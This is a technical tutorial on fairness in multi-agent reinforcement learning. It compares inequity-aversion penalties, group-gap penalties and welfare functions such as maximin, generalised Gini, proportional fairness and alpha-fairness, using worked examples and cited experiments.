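Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the problem for systems trained on people's stated preferences. They prove that a single person who misreports can make the result of one welfare-maximising method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, that person overstates a preference about a feature nobody cares about. They also prove that, with n people, any method under which honesty is always the best strategy achieves at most 1/n of the best possible welfare in the worst case.

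Their partial remedy combines cautious estimates with a median of people's preferences, which limits how far one extreme report can move the result. Under extra assumptions about the data and the available choices, honest reporting is then approximately optimal. The median doesn't give this protection when there are only two agents, because the median of two numbers is normally their midpoint, which an exaggerated report can move as easily as it moves the sum.

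Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, agents report their losses to a coordinator, and each pays for the harm its presence causes the others. Let x_1 range from -10 to 10 again. If agent 1 exaggerates and u stays at 0, agent 2 misses a gain of 110, so agent 1 pays 110 to avoid a loss of 100 and would do better by reporting honestly. But with honest reports, u is 100 and agent 1 still loses 100. Agent 2 pays 100, but agent 1 receives none of it because the mechanism "burns" the payments, as Gemp and colleagues put it. The payments also have to be in a currency that both agents value equally, so the problem of common units returns.

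### Checking for a scaling error

The simplest precaution is to report every agent's loss separately. A total of -10 looks like modest progress, but losses of 100 and -110 show that agent 1 is losing while agent 2 gains. Separate reporting still doesn't show that agent 1's loss should be 200. To detect that error, the designer needs a measurement independent of the training loss, such as minutes of delay or fuel used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward.

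The designer can also vary the scales. Only the ratios between them matter, so with two agents the designer only needs to multiply agent 1's loss by several factors and retrain each time. In Efficient but Unfair, the outcome flips at a factor of 1.1. If the plausible range of scales includes the point where the outcome flips, the designer has to justify the choice of units before trusting the result.

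Some of this requires no retraining, because the exchange rate between two known outcomes is the relative weight at which their totals tie.

Another useful test is whether the total has a lower bound. A quadratic total that curves downward in any direction has none. For other functions, downward curvature is only a warning, as the version with diminishing benefits shows. When no formula is available, the designer can widen the limits on the actions and train again. If the solution keeps changing as the limits widen, as it does in Efficient but Unfair, the total probably has no lower bound.

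If a loss is entered too large, it still passes the test for a lower bound, and the separate losses look normal. Of these checks, only varying the scales is likely to reveal the error.

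## Penalising the gap between agents

Even when every loss is on the right scale, minimising the total loss in Efficient but Unfair sacrifices agent 1. The most direct remedy is to penalise the difference between the agents' losses. Economists developed this idea to explain human behaviour, and machine-learning researchers later used it as a training signal.

### The Fehr-Schmidt model

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, took up a puzzle from laboratory experiments. People often reject unfair offers even when refusing costs them money, yet in competitive markets almost everyone behaves selfishly. Fehr and Schmidt showed that one added assumption could explain both, namely that some people dislike unequal outcomes. They called this inequity aversion. Written with losses instead of payoffs, agent i tries to minimise

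F_i = f_i + a × (average amount by which i is worse off) + b × (average amount by which i is better off)

Both averages are over the N - 1 other agents j. The first is the average of max(f_i - f_j, 0), and the second is the average of max(f_j - f_i, 0).

Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is no larger than a, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They keep b between 0 and 1. At b = 0.5, someone who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. At b = 1, that person would be willing to throw the dollar away to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on a. Someone with a = 4 would pay a dollar to cut a richer opponent's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

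Fehr and Schmidt chose plausible weights from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and a second person accepts or rejects the split. If the second person rejects it, both get nothing. Someone with weight a rejects any share below a/(1 + 2a), so someone with a = 1 rejects anything less than a third. To match the offers and rejections in earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 per cent of people have a = 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. For b, they assumed 0 for 30 per cent, 0.25 for 30 per cent and 0.6 for 40 per cent.

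If several sellers bid for one buyer, the model predicts that the buyer gets the whole gain from the trade, however much the sellers dislike inequality. No single seller can prevent an unequal outcome, so each does better by outbidding the rest.

### An agent's preference and a planner's objective

Inequity aversion can be added to a multi-agent system in two ways. Each agent can have it as a preference, which changes the equilibria. Or a planner (whoever chooses the objective for the whole group) can add the gap between agents to the total loss, which changes the optimum.

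Suppose the agents in the Nash Paradox can play only 0 or 0.95. If both play 0.95, each loses 1.9. An agent that switches to 0 cuts its own loss to 1 but raises the other's to 10.9, so an inequity-averse agent counts its loss as 1 + 9.9b. This exceeds 1.9 when b is greater than 1/11, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. With the full range of actions, b must be at least 0.5, because an agent can also lower its action slightly. Inequity aversion doesn't guarantee that the agents will cooperate, because both playing 0 is still an equilibrium: an agent that moves away from it alone raises its own loss and falls behind the other.

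In Efficient but Unfair, the same preferences do not change the outcome as long as b is below 1. Agents that minimise their own losses already end at zero. If agent 1 moved away from 0, agent 2 could narrow its lead only by raising x_2^2. Each unit of gap it closed would add 1 to its own loss and reduce its penalty for the gap by only b.

If b were above 1 for both agents, every outcome with equal losses would be an equilibrium. They could be stuck at losses of 100 each, with x_1 = 10 and x_2^2 = 210. Either agent could immediately lower its own loss, but neither would, because that would put it ahead of the other.

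The fault in this game lies in the planner's total, so that is where the repair has to go. Adding up the two agents' preferences gives a times the gap from whichever agent is worse off and b times the gap from the other. The planner's objective becomes

f_1 + f_2 + λ |f_1 - f_2|, with λ = a + b

With more than two agents, the penalty is λ/(N - 1) times the sum of the gaps between all pairs. In the earlier Gini example, six pairs of agents differed by 10 apples each, so the penalty is 60λ/4 = 15λ. A planner with λ = 0.4 would value that split of 30 apples the same as 24 apples shared equally.

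### Solving Efficient but Unfair

With x_2 = 0, the losses are u and -1.1u, so the gap is 2.1u. The planner minimises

-0.1u + 2.1λu = (2.1λ - 0.1)u

The bracket is negative when λ is below 1/21 (about 0.048), so u grows without limit. Above 1/21, the minimum is at u = 0, and at exactly 1/21, every u gives the same value. A large enough penalty therefore prevents the sacrifice, but the solution jumps from infinite sacrifice to none as λ crosses 1/21.

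The jump has the same cause as the one that weighted sums produced earlier. While agent 1 is worse off, the penalised total equals

(1 + λ) f_1 + (1 - λ) f_2

so the penalty gives agent 1 more weight, in the ratio (1 + λ)/(1 - λ). That ratio reaches 1.1, the exchange rate in this game, when λ = 1/21. Unlike fixed weights, these switch if agent 2 becomes the worse-off agent, which makes the penalty a simple case of the sorted weights in the next section.

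Choosing λ means deciding how much one agent must gain for each unit the other loses before that loss is acceptable. At λ = 0.5 the ratio is 3, so the planner would still sacrifice agent 1 if agent 2 gained more than 3 for each unit agent 1 lost. At λ = 0.9 the ratio is 19. No λ below 1 rules out sacrifice in every game.

On a curved frontier, the linear penalty changes the solution gradually as λ increases. In the version of the game with diminishing benefits, where agent 2 gains 3 ln(1 + u), the solution is u = 3(1 - λ)/(1 + λ) - 1, as long as that is positive. Agent 1's loss falls from 2 with no penalty to 1 at λ = 0.2 and to 0 at λ = 0.5.

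To get a compromise on the straight frontier, the planner can penalise the square of the gap. The objective is then

-0.1u + λ(2.1u)^2 = -0.1u + 4.41λu^2

Its slope is zero where 8.82λu = 0.1, so u is about 0.0113/λ. The table compares the two penalties.

| λ | Agent 1's loss, linear penalty | Agent 1's loss, squared penalty | Agent 2's loss, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | grows without limit | 11.3 | -12.5 |
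| 0.01 | grows without limit | 1.13 | -1.25 |
| 0.04 | grows without limit | 0.28 | -0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.23 | -0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | -0.02 |

The squared penalty always allows some sacrifice, however large λ is. Its effect also depends on the unit of loss. Switching from minutes to seconds multiplies the total by 60 but the squared gap by 3,600, so the same λ would allow only a sixtieth of the sacrifice. The linear penalty's effect doesn't depend on the unit.

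Fehr and Schmidt's linear model predicts a similar jump in the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. People with b below 0.5 should give nothing, and people with b above 0.5 should give half. In one of the experiments they cite, only about 20 per cent gave nothing and 20 per cent gave half, while the other 60 per cent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data refute the prediction. They solve this by letting the dislike of being ahead grow faster than the lead itself, as it does under a squared penalty.

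Unlike the plain total, both penalties require the agents' losses to be measured from the same zero point. For example, adding 10 to agent 2's recorded loss makes agent 2 appear worse off at the start. Under the linear penalty, any λ above 1/21 then raises u to about 4.76, where the two recorded losses are equal. Agent 1 would take on a real loss to close a gap created only by the added constant.

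### Levelling down

Losses of 2 and 2 give a penalised total of 4, and losses of 2 and 1 give 3 + λ. A planner with λ above 1 therefore prefers the first pair, even though the second is better for one agent and no worse for the other. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it reduces inequality by making someone worse off while helping nobody. In the weighted form of the objective, the better-off agent's weight is 1 - λ. This is negative when λ exceeds 1, so reducing that agent's loss raises the penalised total.

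A planner who controls both actions in Efficient but Unfair never has to level down, because there is no gap to close at u = 0. But if something outside the planner's control held u at 1, the losses would be 1 and -1.1. With λ above 1, the planner would then make agent 2 raise x_2^2 to 2.1 so that both agents lose 1. The total loss would rise from -0.1 to 2, and agent 1 would gain nothing. A λ between 1/21 and 1 therefore repairs this game without levelling down.

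Fehr and Schmidt's limit on b does not keep λ in that range, because λ also includes a. Under their assumed distribution, the average a is 0.85 and the average b is about 0.32, so λ is about 1.17. A planner who added up two average people's preferences would level down because the sum includes the worse-off person's resentment, even though someone with the average b would never throw away money to reduce their own lead. Fehr and Schmidt built their model to predict behaviour, and whether a planner should count resentment as a harm is a separate moral question.

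A squared penalty levels down whenever the gap exceeds 1/(2λ). In Efficient but Unfair, the gap at the solution is only 1/(42λ), well below this threshold. But levelling down could still occur if an agent has a large loss that nobody can reduce.

### Do people dislike gaps?

The choice between (2, 2) and (2, 1) also helps to separate motives that usually lead to the same choice. Someone who dislikes gaps has a reason to choose (2, 2). Someone who cares about the total would choose (2, 1), and someone with what economists call a maximin preference, who cares only about the worst-off person, has no reason to prefer either.

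Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, compared these motives in one-shot experiments. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicted people's choices better than a rival theory of fairness by Bolton and Ockenfels, but seemingly because its predictions agreed with those of maximin preferences. Efficiency, maximin and selfishness together could explain most of the data, including important patterns that neither fairness theory could.

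In their reply, *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004) objected to Engelmann and Strobel's choice of participants. These were students of economics and business administration, who had chosen their field and learned in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. Fehr and colleagues found that non-economists cared much less about efficiency. They first wrote that Engelmann and Strobel's result "relies on" this effect, but in a later version they wrote only that the results were partly based on it.

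The reply is stronger against the efficiency explanation than against the maximin one. It shows that non-economists care less about the total, but they may want to help whoever is worst off rather than dislike gaps as such. The difference matters most to a planner when λ is large, because a heavy gap penalty can favour making the better-off agent worse off even when no one else gains, and a maximin preference never gives a reason to do that.

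### Envy and guilt in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues brought the Fehr-Schmidt model into multi-agent learning in 2018. The original model compares final payoffs, but in a Markov game agents earn rewards at different times. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one a moment later, comparing their rewards at each step would show inequality twice, although the agents are doing equally well.

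The solution was to compare smoothed rewards. At each step, an agent's smoothed reward is its new reward plus a fixed fraction of its previous smoothed reward, so apples count less over time. The agent then trains on its actual reward minus the two inequity penalties, which are calculated from everyone's smoothed rewards. This requires each agent to observe all the others' rewards.

The weights from such a system can't be compared directly with Fehr and Schmidt's, because the penalty applies at every step and one apple keeps adding to it until the apple's effect on the smoothed reward fades. If the smoothed reward keeps 90 per cent of its value from one step to the next, the apple's contributions add up to ten times the first one. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with a per-step a of 5 and b of 0.05.

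Experiments with groups of five agents tested the two kinds of aversion separately: aversion to being worse off, likened to envy, and aversion to being better off, likened to guilt. The results depended heavily on the game.

In Cleanup, guilt helped the group but envy did not. When all five agents were guilt-prone, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group earned a large collective return. Hughes and colleagues say guilt helps because an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce it by cleaning, which produces apples for the others. An envious agent can fine those who are eating, but fines do not make cleaning more attractive.

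In Harvest, envy helped a great deal, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the others when they picked too many apples, and the apples lasted longer. Guilt helped only slightly, because it was a poor guide to how many apples to pick. The right amount depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly.

The sustainable outcome in Harvest was very wasteful because the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines. What looked like a great success in terms of apples was much smaller in terms of rewards.

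Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion works partly by making consequences arrive sooner. An agent that strips a patch of apples loses reward only much later, and learning algorithms have difficulty connecting an action with a distant result. The inequity penalty arrives almost immediately. When they delayed the penalty to test this explanation, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest. This is good evidence that the penalty's timing matters, as well as its effect on which outcomes the agents prefer.

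Their theoretical argument is less convincing. In a simplified short-run model, defectors earn d, cooperators earn c, and x of the N agents cooperate. Guilt, with weight b, lowers a defector's payoff to d - b(d - c)x/N. They conclude that cooperation then gives a higher payoff in some cases. This requires bx/N to exceed 1, and since x cannot exceed N, b must exceed 1. The best b in training was 0.05 per step. Smoothing makes the effective weight larger, but the model does not include it.

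A smaller experiment produced levelling down. Two agents occupied separate rooms, and one room had twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed every uncollected apple from the richer agent's room. Selfish agents had no reason to press it, but envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples by doing so.

Guilt-prone agents had the opposite weakness, because others could exploit them. Cooperation in Cleanup required a large proportion of guilt-prone agents. Hughes and colleagues also warn that the mix of agents needs careful tuning, especially in games with asymmetric outcomes.

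### When the agents are unequal

Fehr and Schmidt had already predicted that cooperation would be harder to sustain when a public good is worth more to some people than to others. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested inequity aversion in learning agents designed to differ from one another, and found that it can reward the wrong behaviour.

They illustrate the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. The sentences below are in years, with the first prisoner's listed first.

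| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 1, 6 | 3, 5 |
| First defects | 0, 8 | 2, 7 |

If the second prisoner defects while the first cooperates, the second still serves longer than the first, so comparing raw sentences makes the exploiter look like the disadvantaged party.

This can go badly in the Fehr-Schmidt model. By defecting against a cooperator, the second prisoner saves one year and also narrows the gap from five years to two, so envy adds 3a to the temptation to defect. Guilt pushes the first prisoner towards cooperating, and once b exceeds 1/3, cooperating is the first prisoner's best choice whatever the second does. The only equilibrium is then for the first to cooperate and the second to exploit this by defecting.

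Demir and colleagues propose three changes. First, they rescale each agent's smoothed reward to run from 0 at its lowest value so far to 1 at its highest. In the example, two cooperating prisoners then score the same, while a prisoner who exploits the other scores 1 and the exploited prisoner scores 0. Second, they multiply each agent's inequity weights by a number specific to that agent, so that agents with more influence can face a stricter standard. Third, they let agents estimate one another's scores from what they can see and what visible neighbours pass on, so no agent has to observe all the others.

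Demir and colleagues tested these changes in two environments, averaging their results over ten training runs. The first was a version of Harvest with ten agents, where half earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. An agent could zap another, removing it from play for 25 steps. The second was Coins, in which two agents each earn a reward for any coin they collect, but an agent loses reward when the other takes a coin of its colour. The low-reward agent earned 0.5 per coin and lost 1 each time the other took a coin of its colour. The high-reward agent earned 1.5 per coin and lost 3.

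In Harvest, standard inequity aversion penalised the low-reward agents so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving. The high-reward agents then collected the remaining apples. A related method, social value orientation, penalises an agent when the ratio between its reward and the others' average departs from a target. When the target was equality, the low-reward agents selectively zapped the high-reward ones, which narrowed the gap.

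With the modified versions, the two types were out of play equally often, and both actively harvested. In Coins, selfish agents took every coin they could, and their average return fell to around zero. With the modified inequity aversion, both agents learned to collect only their own coins, and they learned it faster than with the original method.

The comparison combines all three changes, so it does not show how much each one contributed. The agent-specific weights also required considerable tuning. They were 4 for the low-reward agent and 12 for the high-reward one in Coins, and 4 and 6 in Harvest. Demir and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn these weights during training.

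Rescaling by each agent's range also involves a value judgement. Suppose both actions in Efficient but Unfair run from -10 to 10. Agent 1's loss then ranges from 0 to 100, and agent 2's from -110 to 100. If both play 0, agent 1 has its best possible outcome, while agent 2 is only about halfway between its worst and its best. To put both agents at the same point within their ranges, u would have to rise to about 34, so that agent 1 lost 34 and agent 2 gained 38. Rescaling corrects for differences that should not count, such as the extra five years in the prisoners' example, but here it would treat agent 2's unrealised gains as a disadvantage and make agent 1 worse off to reduce it.

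### Penalising the gap between groups

The methods so far compare individual agents, but a designer may care more about whether one kind of agent does systematically worse. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fair-PPO, which penalises gaps between groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as a mobility impairment. Fair-PPO modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in each update.

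The penalty has two parts. The first is the difference between the groups' average total rewards in the last episode. The second is the difference between their average future rewards, as predicted by the agents' value estimates. It is included because past rewards alone can be a poor guide early in training or in a highly random environment. La Malfa and colleagues gave each part a weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, which makes 25 combinations. Setting both weights to zero gives ordinary PPO.

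One test simulated a hospital with 300 patients a day, some of whom needed help to move around. Three learning agents assigned escorts, directed patients to wards and moved doctors between wards. The penalty applied to the patients' rewards rather than the agents', because the aim was for the agents to treat patients fairly. The table gives the main results, including those for two other fairness methods, FEN and SOTO. FEN uses a controller to switch between efficient and fair behaviour, and SOTO combines a selfish policy with one that optimises a measure of social welfare.

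| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, past 0.25, future 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, past 0.25, future 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, past 0.5, future 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

The largest reduction in the gap, about 22 per cent, came with a 35 per cent fall in patients treated. One of the other settings had a slightly larger gap than ordinary PPO. SOTO treated three and a half times as many patients as the fairest version of Fair-PPO, so patients seem unlikely to prefer the smaller gap.

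The penalty's effect on the number of patients treated is also uncertain. In a separate comparison that grouped patients by priority, ordinary PPO treated about 64 patients a day, compared with 106 here. If PPO's results can vary that much without any penalty, the penalty may explain little of the fall from 106 to 69.

An earlier version of the study, which La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues released in 2025 under the same title, gives clearer evidence of levelling down. It used Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which agents plant, ripen and eat berries of two colours, and half the agents can move only every other turn. Fair-PPO reduced the gap between fast and slow agents by up to 50 to 60 per cent. But in the setting with the smallest gap, the fast agents' rewards fell by 56 per cent and the slow agents' by 53 per cent.

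La Malfa and colleagues present this as a sacrifice that both groups share. A less favourable reading is that halving everyone's reward automatically halves the gap, so the slow agents gave up half their reward and hardly improved their relative position. In another setting, both groups lost 47 per cent of their reward, so the ratio between their rewards did not change.

The penalty did not always reduce rewards. The 2025 study also tried a counterfactual version, which compares rewards in a run where no agent has the impairment with rewards in a run where every agent has it. With one setting of this version, rewards rose by 5 per cent without the impairment and by 18 per cent with it. But the remaining gap was 0.41, compared with 0.25 in the fairest setting, where rewards fell by 38 and 42 per cent.

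## Giving more weight to the worse off

A gap penalty rewards a smaller difference between agents even when every agent ends up worse off. A planner can avoid this by keeping every agent's loss in the objective and giving more weight to the agents that are doing badly. Economists use the term "social welfare function" for a formula that turns individual outcomes into a single score. Most authors write these functions for utilities, where higher is better, so the extra weight goes to the lowest utilities.

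### Three principles

Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced SOTO, require a fair welfare function to satisfy three principles:

- Efficiency: if one outcome is better than another for some agents and worse for none, it scores higher.
- Impartiality, or anonymity: swapping two agents' outcomes leaves the score unchanged.
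- Equity, in the form of the Pigou-Dalton principle: moving some utility from a better-off agent to a worse-off one raises the score, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Utilities of 8 and 6 must therefore score higher than 10 and 4.

Zimmer and colleagues include efficiency in their definition of fairness because, without it, giving everyone nothing would be as good as giving everyone 100.

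The total is efficient and impartial, but *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that sums of this kind generally fail on equity. A transfer between agents leaves the total unchanged.

The Pigou-Dalton principle covers only transfers in which one agent gains exactly what the other loses. In Efficient but Unfair, agent 2 gains 1.1 for each unit agent 1 loses, so the principle doesn't determine whether agent 1 should lose anything.

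### Minimising the largest loss

The simplest way to favour the worst off is to minimise the largest loss, max(f_1, f_2). In terms of utility this is the maximin rule, which many authors trace to the philosopher John Rawls.

In Efficient but Unfair, agent 1's loss is never negative, so the largest loss can't be below zero. The largest loss is zero only when both agents play 0, which is the selfish equilibrium. That equilibrium is therefore the best outcome by this standard, and it would still be the best if agent 2 gained 1,000 for each unit agent 1 lost.

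Helping the worst off sometimes leaves the total payoff unchanged. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) uses a game in which two players choose between a film and a ballet. If they go to the film together, one gets 2 and the other gets 1. At the ballet these payoffs are reversed, and if they split up, both get nothing. The player who chooses first, the leader, gets their preferred outing. Over ten rounds, the payoffs are 20 and 10 if the same player always leads, and 15 each if they take turns. The total is 30 either way, but taking turns raises the lower payoff from 10 to 15.

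Suppose instead that the players toss a coin once to decide who leads all ten rounds. Each expects 15, but one always ends up with 20 and the other with 10. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* recommends applying the welfare function to expected returns, on the grounds that averaging the welfare of individual runs cannot guarantee fairness. By that standard, the coin toss is as good as taking turns. Averaging each run's minimum return gives 10 for the coin toss and 15 for taking turns, so a planner who cares about what happens within each run has a reason to prefer that average.

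The main weakness of minimising the largest loss is that it takes no account of the other agents' losses. If u is fixed at 1, agent 1 loses 1 whatever agent 2 does. Any x_2^2 up to 2.1 then gives the same largest loss, so agent 2 could waste 2.1 units without affecting the score. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the rule satisfies neither efficiency nor the Pigou-Dalton principle in their strict forms. The usual fix, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on.

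### Generalised Gini welfare

Generalised Gini welfare counts every agent but weights them by rank. Written for losses, the planner minimises

w_1 × (largest loss) + w_2 × (second-largest loss) + … + w_N × (smallest loss)

where the weights are positive and w_1 > w_2 > … > w_N. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits the formula to the economist Weymark. It satisfies all three principles. Positive weights make it efficient, sorting makes it impartial, and decreasing weights mean that a transfer to a worse-off agent always helps.

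In Efficient but Unfair, agent 1 is worse off whenever u is above 0, so the result is the same as with fixed weights. u is 0 if w_1 is more than 1.1 times w_2, and grows without limit if w_1 is below that threshold. For example, setting w_1 to 1.05 and w_2 to 1 satisfies all three principles but still leads to an infinite sacrifice.

With two agents, the linear gap penalty is a special case of generalised Gini welfare, with weight 1 + λ on the worse-off agent and 1 - λ on the other, for any λ between 0 and 1. With more agents, the gap penalty's weights fall in equal steps, so for five agents they are 1 + λ, 1 + λ/2, 1, 1 - λ/2 and 1 - λ. Generalised Gini welfare allows any decreasing weights, so a planner can concentrate the extra weight on the worst-off agent or spread it across several.

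*Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) describes the equivalent for large populations. In the standard Gini version, a person ranked a fraction t of the way up from the bottom gets weight 2(1 - t), which is equivalent to using the gap penalty with λ = 1. The paper's own objective averages the outcomes of only the worst-off fraction of people. This violates the Pigou-Dalton principle, because a transfer between two people within that fraction doesn't change the average.

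Equal weights can lead to unfair outcomes in small groups too. Zimmer and colleagues discuss a version that gives the worst-off agent a weight of 1 and everyone else the same small weight. They object that the outcome among the remaining agents may be unfair, since the objective only adds up their utilities.

### Proportional fairness

Gini weights depend on who is worse off, but not on how much worse off they are. Proportional fairness takes the size of the difference into account. It needs positive utilities, so let agent i's utility be c - f_i, where c is the loss at which its utility would reach zero. The planner maximises

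ln(c - f_1) + ln(c - f_2)

or, equivalently, the product of the two utilities, known as Nash welfare. The slope of ln(g) is 1/g, so an extra unit counts twice as much for an agent with a utility of 5 as for one with a utility of 10.

With x_2 = 0, the utilities are c - u and c + 1.1u. The slope of the objective is zero when

1/(c - u) = 1.1/(c + 1.1u)

which gives u = c/22. For c = 10, the losses are about 0.45 and -0.50. The product of the utilities is then about 100.2, compared with 100 when both agents play 0.

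Xu and colleagues also define proportional fairness in percentages, which explains the name. An outcome is proportionally fair if moving to any other outcome changes the agents' utilities by percentages that add up to zero or less. Moving from u = 0.45 to u = 1 lowers agent 1's utility by 5.7 per cent and raises agent 2's by 5.7 per cent, so the move brings no proportional gain.

The logarithm of a utility falls to minus infinity as the utility approaches zero, which keeps agent 1's loss below c. The actual limit in this game is lower. If agent 2 gained r for each unit agent 1 lost, with r above 1, the solution would be

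u = c(r - 1)/(2r)

This is c/4 when r = 2 and approaches c/2 as r grows, so agent 1 never loses more than c/2, however much agent 2 could gain.

The product gives this protection only if the planner also requires both utilities to be positive. With c = 10, u = 100 and x_2^2 = 1,000, the utilities are -90 and -880. Their product is 79,200, so maximising the product alone would favour an outcome that is very bad for both agents.

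The choice of c therefore determines how much agent 1 can lose. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, the zero point is what each side gets if they fail to agree. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) writes the objective as a product of gains over that point. If the agents would otherwise play the selfish equilibrium, c is 0. Agent 1 cannot do better than that equilibrium, so the only acceptable outcome is u = 0.

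Xu and colleagues instead subtract the lowest payoff that any agent can receive. If both actions run from -M to M, the largest possible loss is M^2, so c = M^2 and u = M^2/22. Agent 1 loses about 4.5 when M = 10 and about 455 when M = 100. This is much less than it loses under the total, but the loss still depends on an arbitrary cap on the actions, and c is undefined without a cap.

### Alpha-fairness

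Alpha-fairness adds a parameter that controls how strongly the objective favours the worse off. The planner maximises the sum over agents of

(c - f_i)^(1 - α) / (1 - α)

and uses the logarithm when α = 1. *Operational Research* (2023) credits this generalisation to Mo and Walrand. At α = 0 it is total utility, at α = 1 it is proportional fairness, and as α goes to infinity it approaches maximin. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses an equivalent family and notes that it satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle throughout the range that corresponds to α above 0.

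For α above 0, the solution of Efficient but Unfair is

u = c(q - 1)/(q + 1.1), where q = 1.1^(1/α)

The table gives the losses for c = 10.

| α | Agent 1's loss | Agent 2's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the total) | grows without limit | falls without limit |
| 0.1 | 4.31 | -4.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | -1.00 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 0.45 | -0.50 |
| 2 | 0.23 | -0.25 |
| 10 | 0.05 | -0.05 |
| infinity (maximin) | 0 | 0 |

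A better exchange rate doesn't always justify a larger sacrifice. At α = 2, agent 1's loss rises with the exchange rate until agent 2 gains about 5.8 for each unit agent 1 gives up. At that rate, agent 1 loses about 0.17c. At higher rates its loss falls, because a small sacrifice makes agent 2 so well off that further gains count for little.

*A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) notes that it is often unclear in advance which value of α gives the trade-off a planner wants. Planners usually solve the problem for several values, measure the inequality of each solution and pick one that seems satisfactory. *Operational Research* describes an alternative that may be easier to interpret. It gives special priority to anyone whose utility is within a chosen distance of the worst-off person's. For example, a planner may find it easier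 to say that a ten-minute difference matters than that α should be 2.

### Where a smooth objective stops

Proportional fairness and alpha-fairness belong to a broad family that Zimmer and colleagues describe. Any sum of the form U(g_1) + U(g_2) + … satisfies the three principles if U always rises with utility but rises more slowly as utility grows. Another member of the family doesn't need positive utilities. The planner minimises

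e^(p f_1) + e^(p f_2)

where p is a positive constant. With x_2 = 0, the slope is zero when e^(2.1pu) = 1.1, so u is about 0.045/p. For p = 0.1 the losses are again about 0.45 and -0.50. A small p gives results close to those of the total, and a large p gives results close to those of minimising the largest loss.

These solutions have a common condition. Call the rate at which an objective gets worse as an agent's loss rises that agent's marginal weight. If agent 1 takes on one more small unit of loss, the objective worsens by agent 1's marginal weight and improves by 1.1 times agent 2's. The two effects cancel when

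agent 1's marginal weight / agent 2's marginal weight = 1.1

Under proportional fairness with c = 10, the weights at the solution are 1/9.55 and 1/10.5, a ratio of 1.1. Under the squared gap penalty, they are 22/21 and 20/21, also a ratio of 1.1. The two objectives lead to different values of u because their weights change at different rates as the losses move apart.

On a curved frontier, the ratio has to match the exchange rate at the solution. In the version with diminishing benefits, proportional fairness with c = 10 leads one agent to lose about 1.16 and the other to gain about 2.30, where the exchange rate is about 1.39. Under the plain total, the first agent loses 2 and the second gains 3.3.

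The condition also shows why none of the smooth objectives gives exactly zero. When both losses are zero, a smooth and impartial objective must give the agents equal marginal weights, a ratio of 1. Since the exchange rate is 1.1, a small sacrifice always improves the score. Only an objective with a kink where the losses are equal, such as the largest loss or Gini welfare with a weight ratio above 1.1, can give exactly zero.

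Gemp and colleagues' D3C algorithm, in which each agent learns how much weight to put on the other's loss, also reaches a ratio of about 1.1 in this game, at losses of 1.079 and -1.162, but the ratio doesn't determine those losses. The agents adjust their weights during training, and when the ratio is exactly 1.1, agent 1's weighted loss is the same for every x_1. Learning then stops at whatever value x_1 has, so a run with a different starting point or learning rate could end with a very different loss for agent 1. In a smooth welfare function, the weights depend on the losses, so the ratio reaches 1.1 at only one value of u.

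*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a method for learning fair policies from fixed data, makes the same point more generally. At the policy that maximises welfare, each objective's implicit weight is the slope of its welfare term, which is 1 divided by the return when the terms are logarithms. But fixing those weights and maximising the weighted sum may not recover that policy, because several policies with different welfare can maximise the sum. In Efficient but Unfair, fixed weights of 1/9.55 and 1/10.5 give every u the same weighted sum.

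### Units and zero points

The objectives depend on different assumptions about how agents' outcomes are measured. The table shows which changes to that measurement can alter each objective's ranking of outcomes. For proportional fairness and alpha-fairness, utility means c - f_i, so rescaling utility also rescales c.

| Objective | Rescale one agent's utility | Rescale every agent's utility equally | Add a constant to one agent's utility | Add the same constant to every agent's utility |
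|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | yes | no | no | no |
| Largest loss, generalised Gini | yes | no | yes | no |
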